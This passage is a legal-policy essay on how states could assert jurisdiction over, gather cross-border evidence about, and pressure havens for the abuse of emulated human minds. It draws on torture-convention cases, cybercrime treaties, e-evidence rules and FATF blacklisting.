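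The rule about using power abroad still stands, but states have less freedom to legislate than the court suggested. Van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues (2024), in *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace*, conclude from what states do that a law about conduct abroad needs a recognised basis, usually some link between the state and the conduct. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, describes five bases: territory, the offender's nationality, the victim's nationality, protection of the state, and universality, which needs no link. None of them allows police to cross a border without consent. When Israel abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, other states condemned it. The penalty for breaking the rule can be small, though. In 1992 the US Supreme Court allowed the trial of a man whom the United States had taken from Mexico by force. Ryngaert thinks that police who hack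 into a computer abroad probably break the rule too. If so, police who remotely switched off a prohibited run in another country would presumably break it.

Suppose a man living in state A rents a server in state B. He uses it to torment an emulated person he started from the stolen scan file of a citizen of state C. A and C have banned this, but B has not.

### Territory and a run that moves

Territory is the least controversial ground for jurisdiction. States generally claim jurisdiction over a crime if any of its defining elements took place on their territory, whether the crime began or ended there. The man types his commands in A and the emulated person suffers in B, so both states could claim the case, though B has no law to apply.

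It becomes unclear where the suffering happens if the run moves between data centres or is split among several. Van Benthem and colleagues note that cloud computing already makes it hard for regulators to say where data processing happens. They think lawmakers have therefore begun to rely more on where the results appear. This makes sense for most online offences, since the result may be a website that people can open or a device that stops working, and the country with the server may have little interest in the matter. But an emulated person's suffering happens in the processing, so finding where the result appears would still require finding the machine that is hard to locate.

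A state can prosecute if just one element of the crime took place on its territory. If an emulated mind was run in four countries in one night, all four could therefore have a claim to jurisdiction. American courts have even accepted jurisdiction because emails passed through a server in the United States. Ryngaert objects that defendants cannot foresee that a country's law will apply to them on this basis, but he finds that other states have hardly protested.

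A's claim does not depend on where the server is. International law lets states define the elements of their own crimes, as long as the case has a genuine connection with them. A could therefore define the offence as starting or directing a prohibited run on any computer in the world. The man would then have committed the whole crime at his keyboard. Moving the run would make it harder to prove what happened, but A could still prosecute him.

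C's territorial claim is weaker. If the man sent recordings of the torment to the victim's family in C and demanded money, part of the blackmail would take place there. Otherwise, C would have to rely on the "effects principle", which states use mainly in economic law, for example against foreign companies whose price-fixing raises prices for consumers at home. Van Benthem and colleagues warn that the threshold is uncertain and almost anything online could count as affecting almost everything else.

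### Whose citizen

Few people dispute that states may also apply their criminal law to their own citizens abroad. If the man were a citizen of A, its ban would still bind him after he moved to B. Some states, including the Netherlands, have extended this ground to residents, apparently without opposition. Many states punish citizens for acts abroad only if the act was also a crime where it took place. Ryngaert finds no sign that international law requires this, so A could punish its citizens for runs that B allows. However, an abuser willing to wait could switch his citizenship from A to B before starting.

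A company could put its emulations in a foreign subsidiary. The United States applies some of its sanctions to foreign companies that Americans control, and has kept doing so despite European protests. A state that protects emulations could similarly apply its law to foreign businesses that its own nationals control, but it would need enough economic power to ignore other countries' complaints.

The victim's nationality is the most disputed of the five grounds. Common-law countries long rejected it and now accept it mainly for terrorism. Other countries tend to reserve it for serious crimes. No court has had to decide whether a copy of C's citizen is also a citizen of C. States normally give citizenship by birth, descent or naturalisation, and starting a program is none of these. Without a special law, C could claim that its living citizen was the victim of a theft, but not that the tormented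 copy was its citizen. If C did recognise copies as citizens, it would have to decide whether a thousand unauthorised runs had created a thousand new ones. It could limit recognition to criminal cases, which would protect copies without giving them the vote.

Even then, the ground would cover only C's own citizens, so C probably could not prosecute the man for what he did to any emulations of people from other countries. The Netherlands faced this problem after flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, killing 196 Dutch citizens and many others. It signed an agreement with Ukraine that gave Dutch courts jurisdiction over the killing of the non-Dutch victims. If the case embarrassed B but B did not want to try it, B could make a similar agreement with A or C.

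The protective principle covers threats to the state itself, such as espionage and counterfeiting. It would not normally help an emulated private citizen, but it might apply if the stolen scan file came from an intelligence officer and the operator was interrogating copies of her for secrets. States decide for themselves what threatens their security, so C could try to apply the principle more broadly. Other states might well resist, because they have good reason to fear the same argument. Hong Kong's 2020 security law, for example, covers offences that foreigners commit abroad, and on a literal reading these may include criticism of China.

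Several states may therefore have a valid claim to the same case, and van Benthem and colleagues report that no customary rule ranks them. In practice, the state holding the suspect has a large advantage, which makes A the obvious prosecutor in this example. The serious problem arises when the operator lives in a state without a ban, because C might then have the right to prosecute him but no way to take him into custody.

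### Crimes that any state may try

Some crimes are so grave that universal jurisdiction lets a state try them even if it has no connection with them. Ryngaert divides these crimes into atrocities, such as genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and torture, and crimes against the community of states, such as piracy and terrorism. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts, more than 75% of UN members let their courts try at least one of the atrocity crimes on this basis.

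The legal definition of torture is narrow and does not cover every case of tormenting an emulated person. The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) defines torture as severe physical or mental suffering that someone intentionally inflicts on a person, for purposes such as getting information, punishing or intimidating. A public official must also inflict it, instigate it, or at least consent or acquiesce to it. If a man torments an emulation in secret for his own pleasure, his acts fall outside the definition because no official is involved. His motive might also put them outside it, although the list of purposes is not exhaustive.

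The definition fits a government laboratory much better. An interrogator who ran copies of a prisoner to extract a password would meet every condition if the court accepted an emulation as a person. The word "acquiescence" might also cover officials in B who knew that a company was tormenting emulated people and ignored it.

For crimes within the definition, the convention requires a state to give its courts jurisdiction over torture committed on its territory or by its citizens. The state may also include torture of its citizens if it considers this appropriate. If a suspect from anywhere else is found on its territory, it must either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors, who may drop it for lack of evidence, as they could with any serious crime.

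The convention allows national laws to define torture more widely. State A could therefore make private torture of emulated people a crime and claim the right to try anyone for it, but other states would have no duty under the convention to help. A better solution would be a new treaty that obliges states to extradite or prosecute anyone who tortures emulated people, whether or not an official was involved. Treaties on aircraft hijacking and the financing of terrorism already impose this duty for private offenders. But treaties bind only the states that join them, and a state that profited from hosting prohibited runs would probably stay out.

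### Pinochet, Habré and Raslan

Augusto Pinochet, who ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990, came to London for medical treatment in 1998. British police arrested him at the request of Spain, which wanted to try him for torture and other crimes. According to the leading opinion in the House of Lords' *Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis and Others, Ex Parte Pinochet* (1999), none of the alleged acts were committed in Britain, or by or against British citizens. The judges ruled six to one that being a former head of state did not give him immunity for torture (*The Pinochet Case No. 3*, 1999).

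In a less famous part of the ruling, the House of Lords removed most of the charges, holding that Pinochet's acts must have been crimes in British law when he committed them. Britain had made torture abroad a crime only in September 1988, and most of the alleged torture was earlier. The British government then sent him home in 2000 on grounds of ill health, and he never stood trial in Spain. A state that was late to ban prohibited runs could face the same timing problem and be unable to extradite someone for runs that had already ended, though it could presumably still act on a run that continued after the ban took effect.

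Hissène Habré, the president of Chad from 1982 to 1990, fled to Senegal after losing power. Victims filed a complaint there in 2000, but Senegal's courts found they had no jurisdiction because the country had never passed the legislation the torture convention required. In 2005 Belgium asked for his extradition, but a court in Dakar ruled that he was immune. Belgium then sued Senegal. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 20 July 2012* (2012) explains that the convention requires a state to prosecute a suspect, though the state can release itself from that duty by extraditing him. The court held that neither a lack of money nor the rulings of its own courts excused Senegal's delay. It also held that each member state owes the duty to prosecute to all the others, so any of them can sue over a breach, even if none of its citizens was a victim.

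Senegal and the African Union set up a special court, which sentenced Habré to life in prison in 2016. The International Commission of Jurists' *Chad* (2026) calls this the first time one country's domestic courts had convicted another's former leader under universal jurisdiction. His victims had campaigned for 25 years. The court awarded them about €123 million, but they had received roughly €15 million by 2026.

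The third case concerned a much less senior official, Anwar Raslan, who ran the investigation unit at the al-Khatib detention centre in Syria. Staff under his command tortured at least 4,000 people there between April 2011 and September 2012. German prosecutors opened a general investigation into Syrian state crimes in 2011, and police arrested him in 2019. In January 2022 a court in Koblenz sentenced him to life for crimes against humanity, including 27 murders. TRIAL International's *Anwar Raslan*, a case file by a Swiss organisation that pursues such prosecutions, shows how much the trial depended on people who had got out of Syria. Survivors and former insiders testified, and a defector had brought out 26,938 photographs. If an operator of emulated minds worked alone and erased his victims, there would be no survivors or insiders to testify.

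In all three cases, the abuse had ended years before the arrest. Pinochet and Habré had lost power, and Raslan had left his post. The prosecutions could therefore take decades without prolonging anyone's torture. But a prohibited run might still be in progress during the prosecution. At 100 times normal speed, the ten years or so between the start of the German investigation and Raslan's sentence would be over a thousand years for an emulated captive.

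### How often, and against whom

TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026) counts 86 cases in 20 countries during 2025, with 34 new cases and 23 convictions. Its partner organisation FIDH gives 91 cases in its announcement of the same review, *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026). For the previous edition, FIDH's *Universal jurisdiction annual review* (2025) reported 95 cases, 36 of them new, and 27 convictions. These figures do not support TRIAL International's statement that the numbers are increasing every year. The practice seems to be spreading to more countries without growing much overall.

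The number of true universal jurisdiction cases is also smaller than the headline figure. ECCHR's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026) explains that the count includes cases based on the suspect's or the victim's nationality but leaves out investigations that prosecutors have kept confidential.

Critics say that states choose these cases selectively. TRIAL International concedes that power influences the results and that many places with mass atrocities hardly appear in the record. Ryngaert reports that most defendants are low- or mid-level offenders who fled to the country that tried them. Belgium and Spain once had much more ambitious laws but narrowed them after other states objected. One reply is that the escape of other torturers did not make Raslan's victims any worse off. The Habré trial partly answers the complaint that Western countries use universal jurisdiction to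 judge everyone else, since an African court tried Habré with the African Union's backing. But selectivity would matter a good deal for emulations, because states would find it much easier to prosecute a lone operator from a weak country than the head of a powerful country's military laboratory.

Private operators have no immunity from prosecution. The Pinochet ruling also denied it to a former head of state accused of torture, though the Dakar court reached the opposite result six years later. Serving heads of state and foreign ministers are still immune from other countries' courts, so the people most able to stop an official programme of abuse could not be prosecuted there while in office.

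The suspect's absence is probably the greatest obstacle to prosecution, because most national laws require him to be in the country. In Switzerland, for example, TRIAL International can press charges only if the suspect is there, according to Swissinfo. Campaigners therefore watch where suspects travel. This is a reasonable strategy against people who go abroad, such as retired generals seeking medical care, but it would work less well against someone content to stay at home with a computer. Some countries try defendants in their absence. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men over flight MH17, though none of them was in custody. Such a verdict can make travel risky for the person convicted, but it would not free emulated minds held on a server.

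### Child abuse committed abroad

Laws against sexual abuse of children abroad are a more promising model for private offenders, because they apply based on the offender's nationality or residence, whether or not an official was involved. The United States strengthened its version in the PROTECT Act of 2003. In Britain, section 72 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 lets courts try British nationals for sexual offences against children abroad, even if the act was legal where it happened. For residents who are not nationals, the act must also have been a crime in the other country. If A copied this rule, it could punish a citizen who moved to B and started a prohibited run there, but not a foreign resident of A who did the same on a trip to B, because B has no ban.

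These laws have led to severe sentences. In 2016 a London court gave Richard Huckle, a British man, 22 life sentences for abusing children in Malaysia. But one case is little evidence of how often prosecutors use such laws, and the annual reviews of universal jurisdiction count only international crimes such as torture and genocide. A similar law for emulations might therefore not lead to many convictions.

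Huckle had to travel to reach his victims, and police arrested him when he flew back to Britain. The man in A can reach his victims without leaving home. Police in A can arrest him under ordinary territorial law, but most of the evidence is on a server in B.

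## Getting evidence from another country

Police in A have arrested the man and found payments on his laptop to a hosting company in B. They cannot search the company's data centre themselves, and the company does not normally have to obey A's courts. States traditionally get such evidence through mutual legal assistance, a formal procedure in which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case.

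The main treaty on computer crime is the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention. It had 82 member states at the end of June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime@CoE Update* (2026). The newer United Nations Convention against Cybercrime describes in detail how one country requests evidence from another (text in Council of the EU, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, 2025). It is not yet in force, but requests under older treaties work in much the same way.

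### One request, step by step

A's police would first try to preserve the evidence. Under the UN convention, every member state must have a contact point available 24 hours a day. B's contact point could get the hosting company to preserve the data for at least 60 days while A prepares its full request. The convention counts programs as electronic data, so the emulated person would be part of the data to preserve. Preserving her would probably mean copying her, which the assumed law forbids without consent, so A would need an exception for evidence. The copy would be useful if somebody erased the original, but making it would not stop the original from running.

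A's prosecutor then writes the request, which must summarise the facts, describe the evidence A wants and explain its purpose. Where possible, it should also identify the suspect and give the computer's location. A translates the request into a language B accepts and sends it to B's central authority, the office B has designated to receive such requests.

The central authority passes the request to a local prosecutor or court, which carries it out under B's law. That law may be inadequate. By the end of 2025, only 54% of states had specific powers to secure electronic evidence broadly in place, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*, and many countries still rely on general rules about search and seizure. If the request succeeds, officers collect the data from the company, and the central authority sends the data to A.

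This usually takes months. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average, and a Council of Europe committee concluded a year later that six to 24 months was normal. Those figures are old, but the UN convention sets no deadline and only requires B to act "as soon as possible". A captive running at 100 times normal speed would experience ten months as more than 80 years.

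B's contact point can also help provide data quickly in an emergency. However, the convention defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to the life or safety of a "natural person", which in law means a human being rather than, say, a company. A state that regards emulations as software would not accept that anyone was in danger.

### If B sees only software

The request could fail altogether because of dual criminality, the rule that a state helps only if the act is also a crime under its own law. B does not ban prohibited runs, so the man committed no crime under its law by renting a server and running the program on it.

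Article 40 of the UN convention lets B decline for this reason, though B may still choose to help. If it refuses, it must give its reasons. B must discuss with A whether it could help on some conditions before refusing on certain other grounds, such as a threat to its sovereignty, but not before refusing for lack of dual criminality. B can also refuse if its own law would bar its officers from taking the same steps in a similar case at home. So B might be unable to help even if it wants to, because its judges may be able to issue a search warrant only for something that B treats as a crime.

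Dual criminality does not normally apply to the first step, preserving the data. But for crimes the convention does not list, B can reserve the right to refuse even this step if it expects the full request to fail. If B refuses, A's request could end within a day, and the hosting company would be free to delete everything.

Under Article 35, the two countries' offences can have different names as long as the underlying conduct is a crime in both. A could therefore look for something else the man did that B does punish. If he got the scan file by breaking into a clinic's computer in C, A could ask B to search the server for stolen data, since hacking is a crime almost everywhere.

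The drawback is that A may use what B sends only for the case named in the request, unless B agrees to more. Even if the server's logs showed what the man did to the emulated person, A could use them only to convict him of handling stolen data. The search might still end the abuse, because the convention requires members to let their police seize computers and make the data on them inaccessible. If officers in B took the server away to look for a stolen file, the emulation would stop running, even though B's law did not recognise that anyone was suffering. But B would have no legal reason to look after the emulated person, and might return the server to its owner or wipe it when the case was closed.

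### Offences that already exist

A could use other crimes too, depending on how the man got the scan file and what he did with it. The text published by the Council of the EU requires every member to criminalise a list of acts, and several of these could apply to emulations without any new law.

The offence of unauthorised access covers an outsider who breaks into a clinic's computer, but it covers an employee less well. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not broken the main American hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database. A technician who was allowed to open scan files and took one home might have the same defence. The offence also doesn't cover buying a file that someone else stole, or what happens while an emulation is running.

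The convention's offence of computer-related theft or fraud may not cover copying a scan file. It requires that another person lose property and that the offender intend to gain money or other property. A scan file could well count as property, since the definition includes intangible assets, but a court might find that nobody had lost it because the original stayed in place. A man who wanted the file for his own pleasure may not have been seeking that kind of gain either.

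A separate offence, damaging, deleting or altering data "without right", describes quite well what a captor might do to an emulated mind, but B would probably consider him entitled to alter files on his own server. A prosecutor could argue that nobody has a right to alter a stolen file. That might work against a thief, but not against a company that made the scan itself. If the company had invented a record of the person's consent, it might be guilty of computer-related forgery, but a private abuser would have no need to forge such a record.

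Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. World Trade Organization members must protect such information, and in the United States stealing it can lead to ten years in prison. A company that spent a fortune scanning a famous engineer's brain could probably use this law against someone who stole the scan. But the legal victim would be the company, so the law would not stop it from running a thousand copies of the engineer against her will. A hospital's scan of an ordinary patient might have no commercial value and therefore no protection.

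The law is much stronger if the scanned person was a child. States must criminalise making, sharing, viewing and possessing sexual abuse material that depicts or represents anyone under 18. The Council of Europe reports that in June 2026 the committees overseeing two European treaties on the subject stated that the treaties' rules apply whatever technology is used to create the material, including AI. Sexual images of an emulated child would therefore probably be illegal in most countries, and investigators could get help with such a case almost anywhere.

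But these laws cover material, and the UN definition requires visual material and lets states add text and sound, so a run that left no recording might fall outside it. The definition covers material depicting torture only if that material is "sexual in nature". States may also limit the offence to material that shows an existing person or visually depicts the abuse of a child, and a defendant could argue that an emulation is not an existing person. Age would also be a difficulty. A girl scanned at twelve who had then lived for ten years inside a computer would have the memories of a 22-year-old, perhaps in a simulated body that still looked twelve.

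The convention includes an offence of spreading intimate images of adults without their consent. It covers a "visual recording" made by any means, which might include images from inside a simulation, but merely watching them would not be a crime.

None of these offences covers the emulated person's suffering itself. They would mainly give police in B a lawful reason to open the server. They would be most useful against thieves and people who share recordings, and of no use against an operator who obtained the file lawfully, kept everything private and tormented an adult.

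### Orders sent straight to the company

Mutual legal assistance is slow partly because two governments have to handle each request. Newer laws let investigators go directly to the company that holds the data.

The American version, the CLOUD Act, grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Prosecutors demanded them in 2013, Microsoft refused, and the case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the act in 2018. The act requires companies within American jurisdiction to hand over data they possess or control, wherever it is stored. It also allows agreements that let a foreign state's investigators send orders directly to American companies. Britain concluded the first such agreement, which covers crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years and does not require the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

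If the server in B belonged to an American cloud company and A had such an agreement, A could order the company to hand over the records without asking B, even though neither B nor the United States had banned runs of this kind. The company could object to the order. Without an agreement, A would have to send an ordinary request to the United States.

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation became applicable on 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* explains that a company that receives an order must produce the data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, and that authorities can order it to preserve data for 60 days, extendable by 30. A company that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The eight-hour clock starts today*. For an emulated captive running at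 100 times normal speed, ten days would be almost three years and eight hours about a month, both far less than the 80 years that an ordinary request might take.

The regulation also reduces the dual criminality problem. Investigators who want the content of someone's data normally have to notify the authorities in the country where the company receives the order, and those authorities can object that the act isn't a crime there. Investigators don't have to notify them if the suspect lives in the investigators' own country and committed the crime there. If A and B were both in the EU, this exception would cover the man at his keyboard in A.

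For unlawful runs, though, the rules have several gaps. CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* lists the services the regulation covers: electronic communications, domain names and internet addresses, and some online and cloud services that store or process users' data. The list doesn't include a machine in somebody's spare room. Bird & Bird point out that the regulation also reaches only data that a company has already stored when the order is made. A could therefore get the man's payment details, logs and any saved copies of the emulation, but the order would not require the company to switch off the run. A large cloud company would probably close the account once it understood what was happening, while a host that sells secrecy might warn its customer.

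It is too early to know how well the system works. On the day the system started, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported significant gaps in how the Netherlands and many other member states had implemented it.

The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention has a similar aim but a narrower scope. It would let investigators ask foreign companies directly for subscriber information, such as a customer's name and payment details, and ask domain registrars who owns a web address. They would still need the other government's help to get the logs of the run. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists 52 signatories, but only four had ratified the protocol by April 2026, one short of the five needed for it to take effect.

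Even states that have ratified the protocol want to keep some control. According to Verdragenbank's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*, a page of the Dutch treaty register, Hungary and Costa Rica require a prosecutor, a judge or another independent authority to issue or supervise each order. Both also want their own prosecutors to receive a copy when the company does. If B joined on these terms, its officials would learn of the case at once and might try to stop the company from answering.

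### Any serious crime

The most useful part of the UN convention for protecting emulations is Article 35, which extends evidence sharing beyond the crimes the convention lists to electronic evidence of "any serious crime". Article 2 defines a serious crime as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. If A's parliament set the maximum for a prohibited run at five years, A could request evidence under the convention as it stands. The definition doesn't specify whose law sets the sentence, but presumably it is the law of the investigating state.

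A long prison sentence for the crime would only allow A to request help, and B could still refuse for lack of dual criminality. The duty to extradite covers only the crimes on the convention's list, so A could ask for the server's logs but would need another treaty to have an operator who lived in B extradited. Investigators might watch commands arriving at a server by intercepting data in transit, but states promise only to "endeavour" to help each other do this.

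The convention has also not yet taken effect. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories, including Australia, Canada, Britain and two-thirds of the EU's members. Only three states have ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The United States has not signed. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia, which first proposed the convention, plans to submit it to its parliament, with reservations, by the end of 2026.

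### The danger of a broad treaty

heise online's *Unlimited Evidence Gathering* reports that civil rights activists and technology companies have opposed the convention for years because they fear disproportionate surveillance that governments could use for repression. Under the convention's definition of serious crime, a government that punishes criticism of its president with five years in prison could ask other states for a critic's messages on the same terms as A asks for the logs of a prohibited run. The convention also requires members to have powers to intercept communications, and leaves most details of the safeguards to each country's own law.

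Defenders reply that crime is increasing and that police need each other's help. The Danish justice minister, Peter Hummelgaard, made this case on behalf of the EU, citing fraud, large hacking attacks and the sexual exploitation of children. Article 6 of the convention rules out any reading that permits the suppression of human rights, and a state may refuse to help if it has substantial grounds to believe that a request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Meduza adds that the convention does not require states to record everyone's internet traffic, only to be able to help with individual requests, and that the Budapest Convention already requires powers to intercept traffic.

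These protections allow a state to refuse a request but mostly don't require it to. They would protect a critic whose emails were in a country that wanted to protect him, but would do little if that country wanted to please his government. Two repressive states could easily help each other without a treaty, though, so the objection is strongest for countries in between, whose officials may be too busy or too poorly informed to notice a request's real purpose.

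This problem has no easy solution for emulations, because dual criminality protects people who criticise their government as well as people who torture emulations. If a state had to help with every crime that another state punished severely, it would also have to help governments that jail their critics. A narrower remedy would be for states to agree on a definition of the emulation offence and each make it a crime at home. Dual criminality would then no longer protect people who committed that offence, but it would still protect critics.

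States will soon have a chance to add offences to the convention. Propp reports that a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider negotiating a protocol, and warns that Russia could use it to promote its efforts to control information. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) compares the proposals that governments have already submitted. China wants to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. Russia's long list includes extremism and offences about historical content, and ends with a provision covering any other intentional unlawful act that is committed through a computer system and causes substantial harm.

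A provision that broad could cover tormenting an emulated person, at least in states where that was unlawful. But it could also cover almost anything else a government disliked, so it would be a bad way to protect emulations.

Other governments want strict tests for new offences. Norway opposes adding a crime unless using a computer materially changes its nature, scale or impact. Britain would first ask whether the convention is insufficient and then whether other international agreements leave a real gap. An emulation offence should pass both tests once emulations exist. Nobody could commit it without a computer, and the torture convention covers only cases that involve officials. Until then there are no victims, and Anjum and Abdalla argue that even a serious harm is not enough to show that a new international offence is necessary.

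### When nobody knows which country to ask

A request for mutual legal assistance must go to a particular state, and that state's duty to search covers only computers on its own territory. If the man had paid in cryptocurrency and connected to the server through an anonymity network, his laptop might show that the server exists but not where it is. The Council of Europe describes electronic evidence as being in "foreign, multiple, shifting or unknown jurisdictions", and gives this as a reason only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to a prosecution or a court decision.

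The UN convention lets investigators trace a connection from country to country. State A can ask state B's contact point where the data are. If B finds that the traffic passed through a company in another state, it must quickly give A enough information to identify that company, and A can then approach that state. This works if each company has kept records and the server stays where it is. If the operator moves the run every night and each state takes two days to answer, the run will have moved before A gets each answer. A well-run anonymity network also keeps no records that would reveal the whole path.

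The location of data matters much less when A knows which company controls it. A cloud provider may store a customer's data in several countries and still be able to retrieve it from one office. Orders under the CLOUD Act and the e-Evidence Regulation are useful in such cases because they go to whoever controls the data. They don't help when the data is on a private server whose owner is unknown.

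Officers might also find the man's laptop unlocked and connected to the server. The UN convention requires A to let its police extend a search from one computer to another, but only if they have grounds to believe that the second is also in A. The Budapest Convention goes a little further by letting investigators open data stored in another member state if somebody with the legal authority to disclose the data voluntarily agrees. This doesn't clearly help when nobody can tell whether the server is in a member state. Some police forces hack such servers anyway, as the section on concealed servers discusses.

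In this case A at least has the man in custody. The UN convention requires members to have the power to order a person on their territory to hand over data he controls, and it does not limit the order to data stored there. Many countries will not force a suspect to incriminate himself, but prosecutors could offer him a shorter sentence if he cooperated. He could then log in from A, save the emulated people in their present state and stop the run before the request to B had been translated.

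## Pressure on states that shelter abuse

State B can refuse to help State A as long as B has no ban of its own. But A and its allies can pressure B to stop being a haven. Governments already pressure each other this way over money laundering, mainly through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which has no power of its own to punish anyone.

The G7 countries set up the FATF in 1989 because banning the laundering of drug profits in one country achieved little if the money could go through another. It has about 40 members, no standing charter and no legally binding rules, as the political scientist Julia Morse explained in a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. Under its forty Recommendations, a state should, for example, make it a crime to launder money or finance terrorism, require banks to check who their customers are, and have an office that receives banks' reports of suspicious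 payments. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have agreed to follow the same standards, some of them under pressure.

The FATF uses mutual evaluations, in which experts from several countries inspect another country, to check whether states comply. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the procedure. A team of about five people, including at least one legal, one financial and one police specialist, studies the country's documents and then visits for about ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, a plenary meeting discusses the team's report and decides its final content. The current round, which began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years, puts more weight than earlier rounds on whether a country's laws work in practice.

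### The two lists

The FATF can put a country with serious failings on one of two public lists, which it updates every February, June and October. Countries on the milder grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", have committed to fix their problems within an agreed time (FATF, 2026). Countries that make too little progress or refuse to cooperate can go on the blacklist, officially "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action". The FATF asks other states to apply extra checks to blacklisted countries and, in the worst cases, countermeasures.

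FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June. At the end of October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which mentions no additions. That leaves 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. The blacklist still contains Iran and North Korea, which face countermeasures, and Myanmar, which faces only extra checks. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that Vietnam also got a warning about slow reform.

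The grey list costs a country money through the banking system, although it does not forbid any payment. A bank in a small country usually cannot send payments abroad by itself, so it keeps an account with a large foreign bank, called a correspondent bank, which passes them on. Regulators can fine the large bank heavily for failing to screen its customers. Morse puts such fines at close to $2 billion in 2021, and Standard Chartered paid $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches.

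The large bank therefore has to look harder at risky customers, but it can't easily tell which countries are risky. The FATF's list gives a clear answer that is easy to put into a computer model. Once a country is on it, payments take longer and cost more, and some foreign banks decide the business isn't worth the trouble. Local banks, which rarely ask for more regulation, then press their own government to do whatever will get the country off the list. Morse calls this "unofficial market enforcement".

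Some governments also write the lists into law. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that British banks must apply enhanced checks to anyone established in a blacklisted country. Since 30 June 2026, this automatic duty has covered only blacklisted countries. Banks must still apply the checks wherever they judge the risk to be high, so a grey listing's effect in Britain now depends more on their judgement.

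### What a listing costs

Countries on the grey list tend to have weak institutions, which put investors off anyway, so a fall in investment after a listing doesn't prove that the list caused it. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, tried to separate the two causes. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 countries, mostly emerging or developing economies. Of the 81, 28 had been grey-listed. From 2,842 candidate variables, such as American interest rates and the country's credit rating, they used a statistical method called lasso to select those that best predicted capital inflows and, separately, those that best predicted a listing. They then estimated the effect of a listing with an ordinary regression that controlled for every variable selected in either step.

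Kida and Paetzold's main estimate is that inflows were lower by 7.6% of GDP (95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%) in the three quarters on each side of a listing's announcement. With one quarter on each side, the fall was 4.8%. Only about 0.7% of their observations came from listings, and inflows tended to rebound after the first fall, perhaps because investors had overreacted.

Lagarda and Verastegui, of the Inter-American Development Bank, found a much smaller effect with newer data. They covered 86 countries, 45 of which had been grey-listed, and estimated that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Since most other influences would change gradually, they also looked for a sudden break at the date of publication, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Their figures are lower partly because they tried to separate the effect of the official listing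 from the effect of what investors had already learned during the evaluation. When a country left the list, its inflows recovered only 40 to 70% of what they had lost.

Several older studies found little or no effect, and Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that the results depend on which countries and listings researchers include. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, Collin, Cook and Soramäki used records of payment messages between banks and found that listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer payments, but they found limited evidence of any effect on trade. So a listing probably costs a country some foreign money, but the largest estimates look doubtful. All these studies mainly measure formal channels, and some of the missing money may have moved to informal dealers or cryptocurrency.

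### What a listing does to the law

In 2009 about 20 countries had a strong law against financing terrorism, and about six years later more than 100 did. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that listing was a major cause. She reported in a later talk that almost every listed country adopted such a law, while a country that stayed off the list had about a 25% chance of adopting one within 60 months. Countries that relied heavily on cross-border banking moved fastest, which is consistent with banks applying the pressure.

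None of the countries that the FATF went on to list had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20% of those never listed, so it was not simply listing countries that were about to reform anyway. However, the FATF tells each listed country what it must do to get off the list, so Morse's figures show that governments will pass a law when the FATF asks for one, not that they enforce it.

The threat of a harsher listing may put more pressure on a state than its initial listing. Foreign banks' lending to the Philippines hardly changed when the country first went on the FATF's grey list, but fell sharply when the FATF threatened to move it into a harsher category. Companies that handle remittances from Filipinos abroad then became important advocates of reform.

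### Paper laws and poor countries

Many critics think that the system produces compliance mainly on paper. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research arguing that listings trap developing countries in cycles of costly but superficial reform. They note that their own results concern the pressure on banks and do not show whether money laundering fell. Morse says that there is hardly any good data on laundering. Countries suffer fewer terrorist attacks after they adopt a comprehensive law on terrorist financing, but she warns that governments worried about terrorism may have been taking many other measures at the same time.

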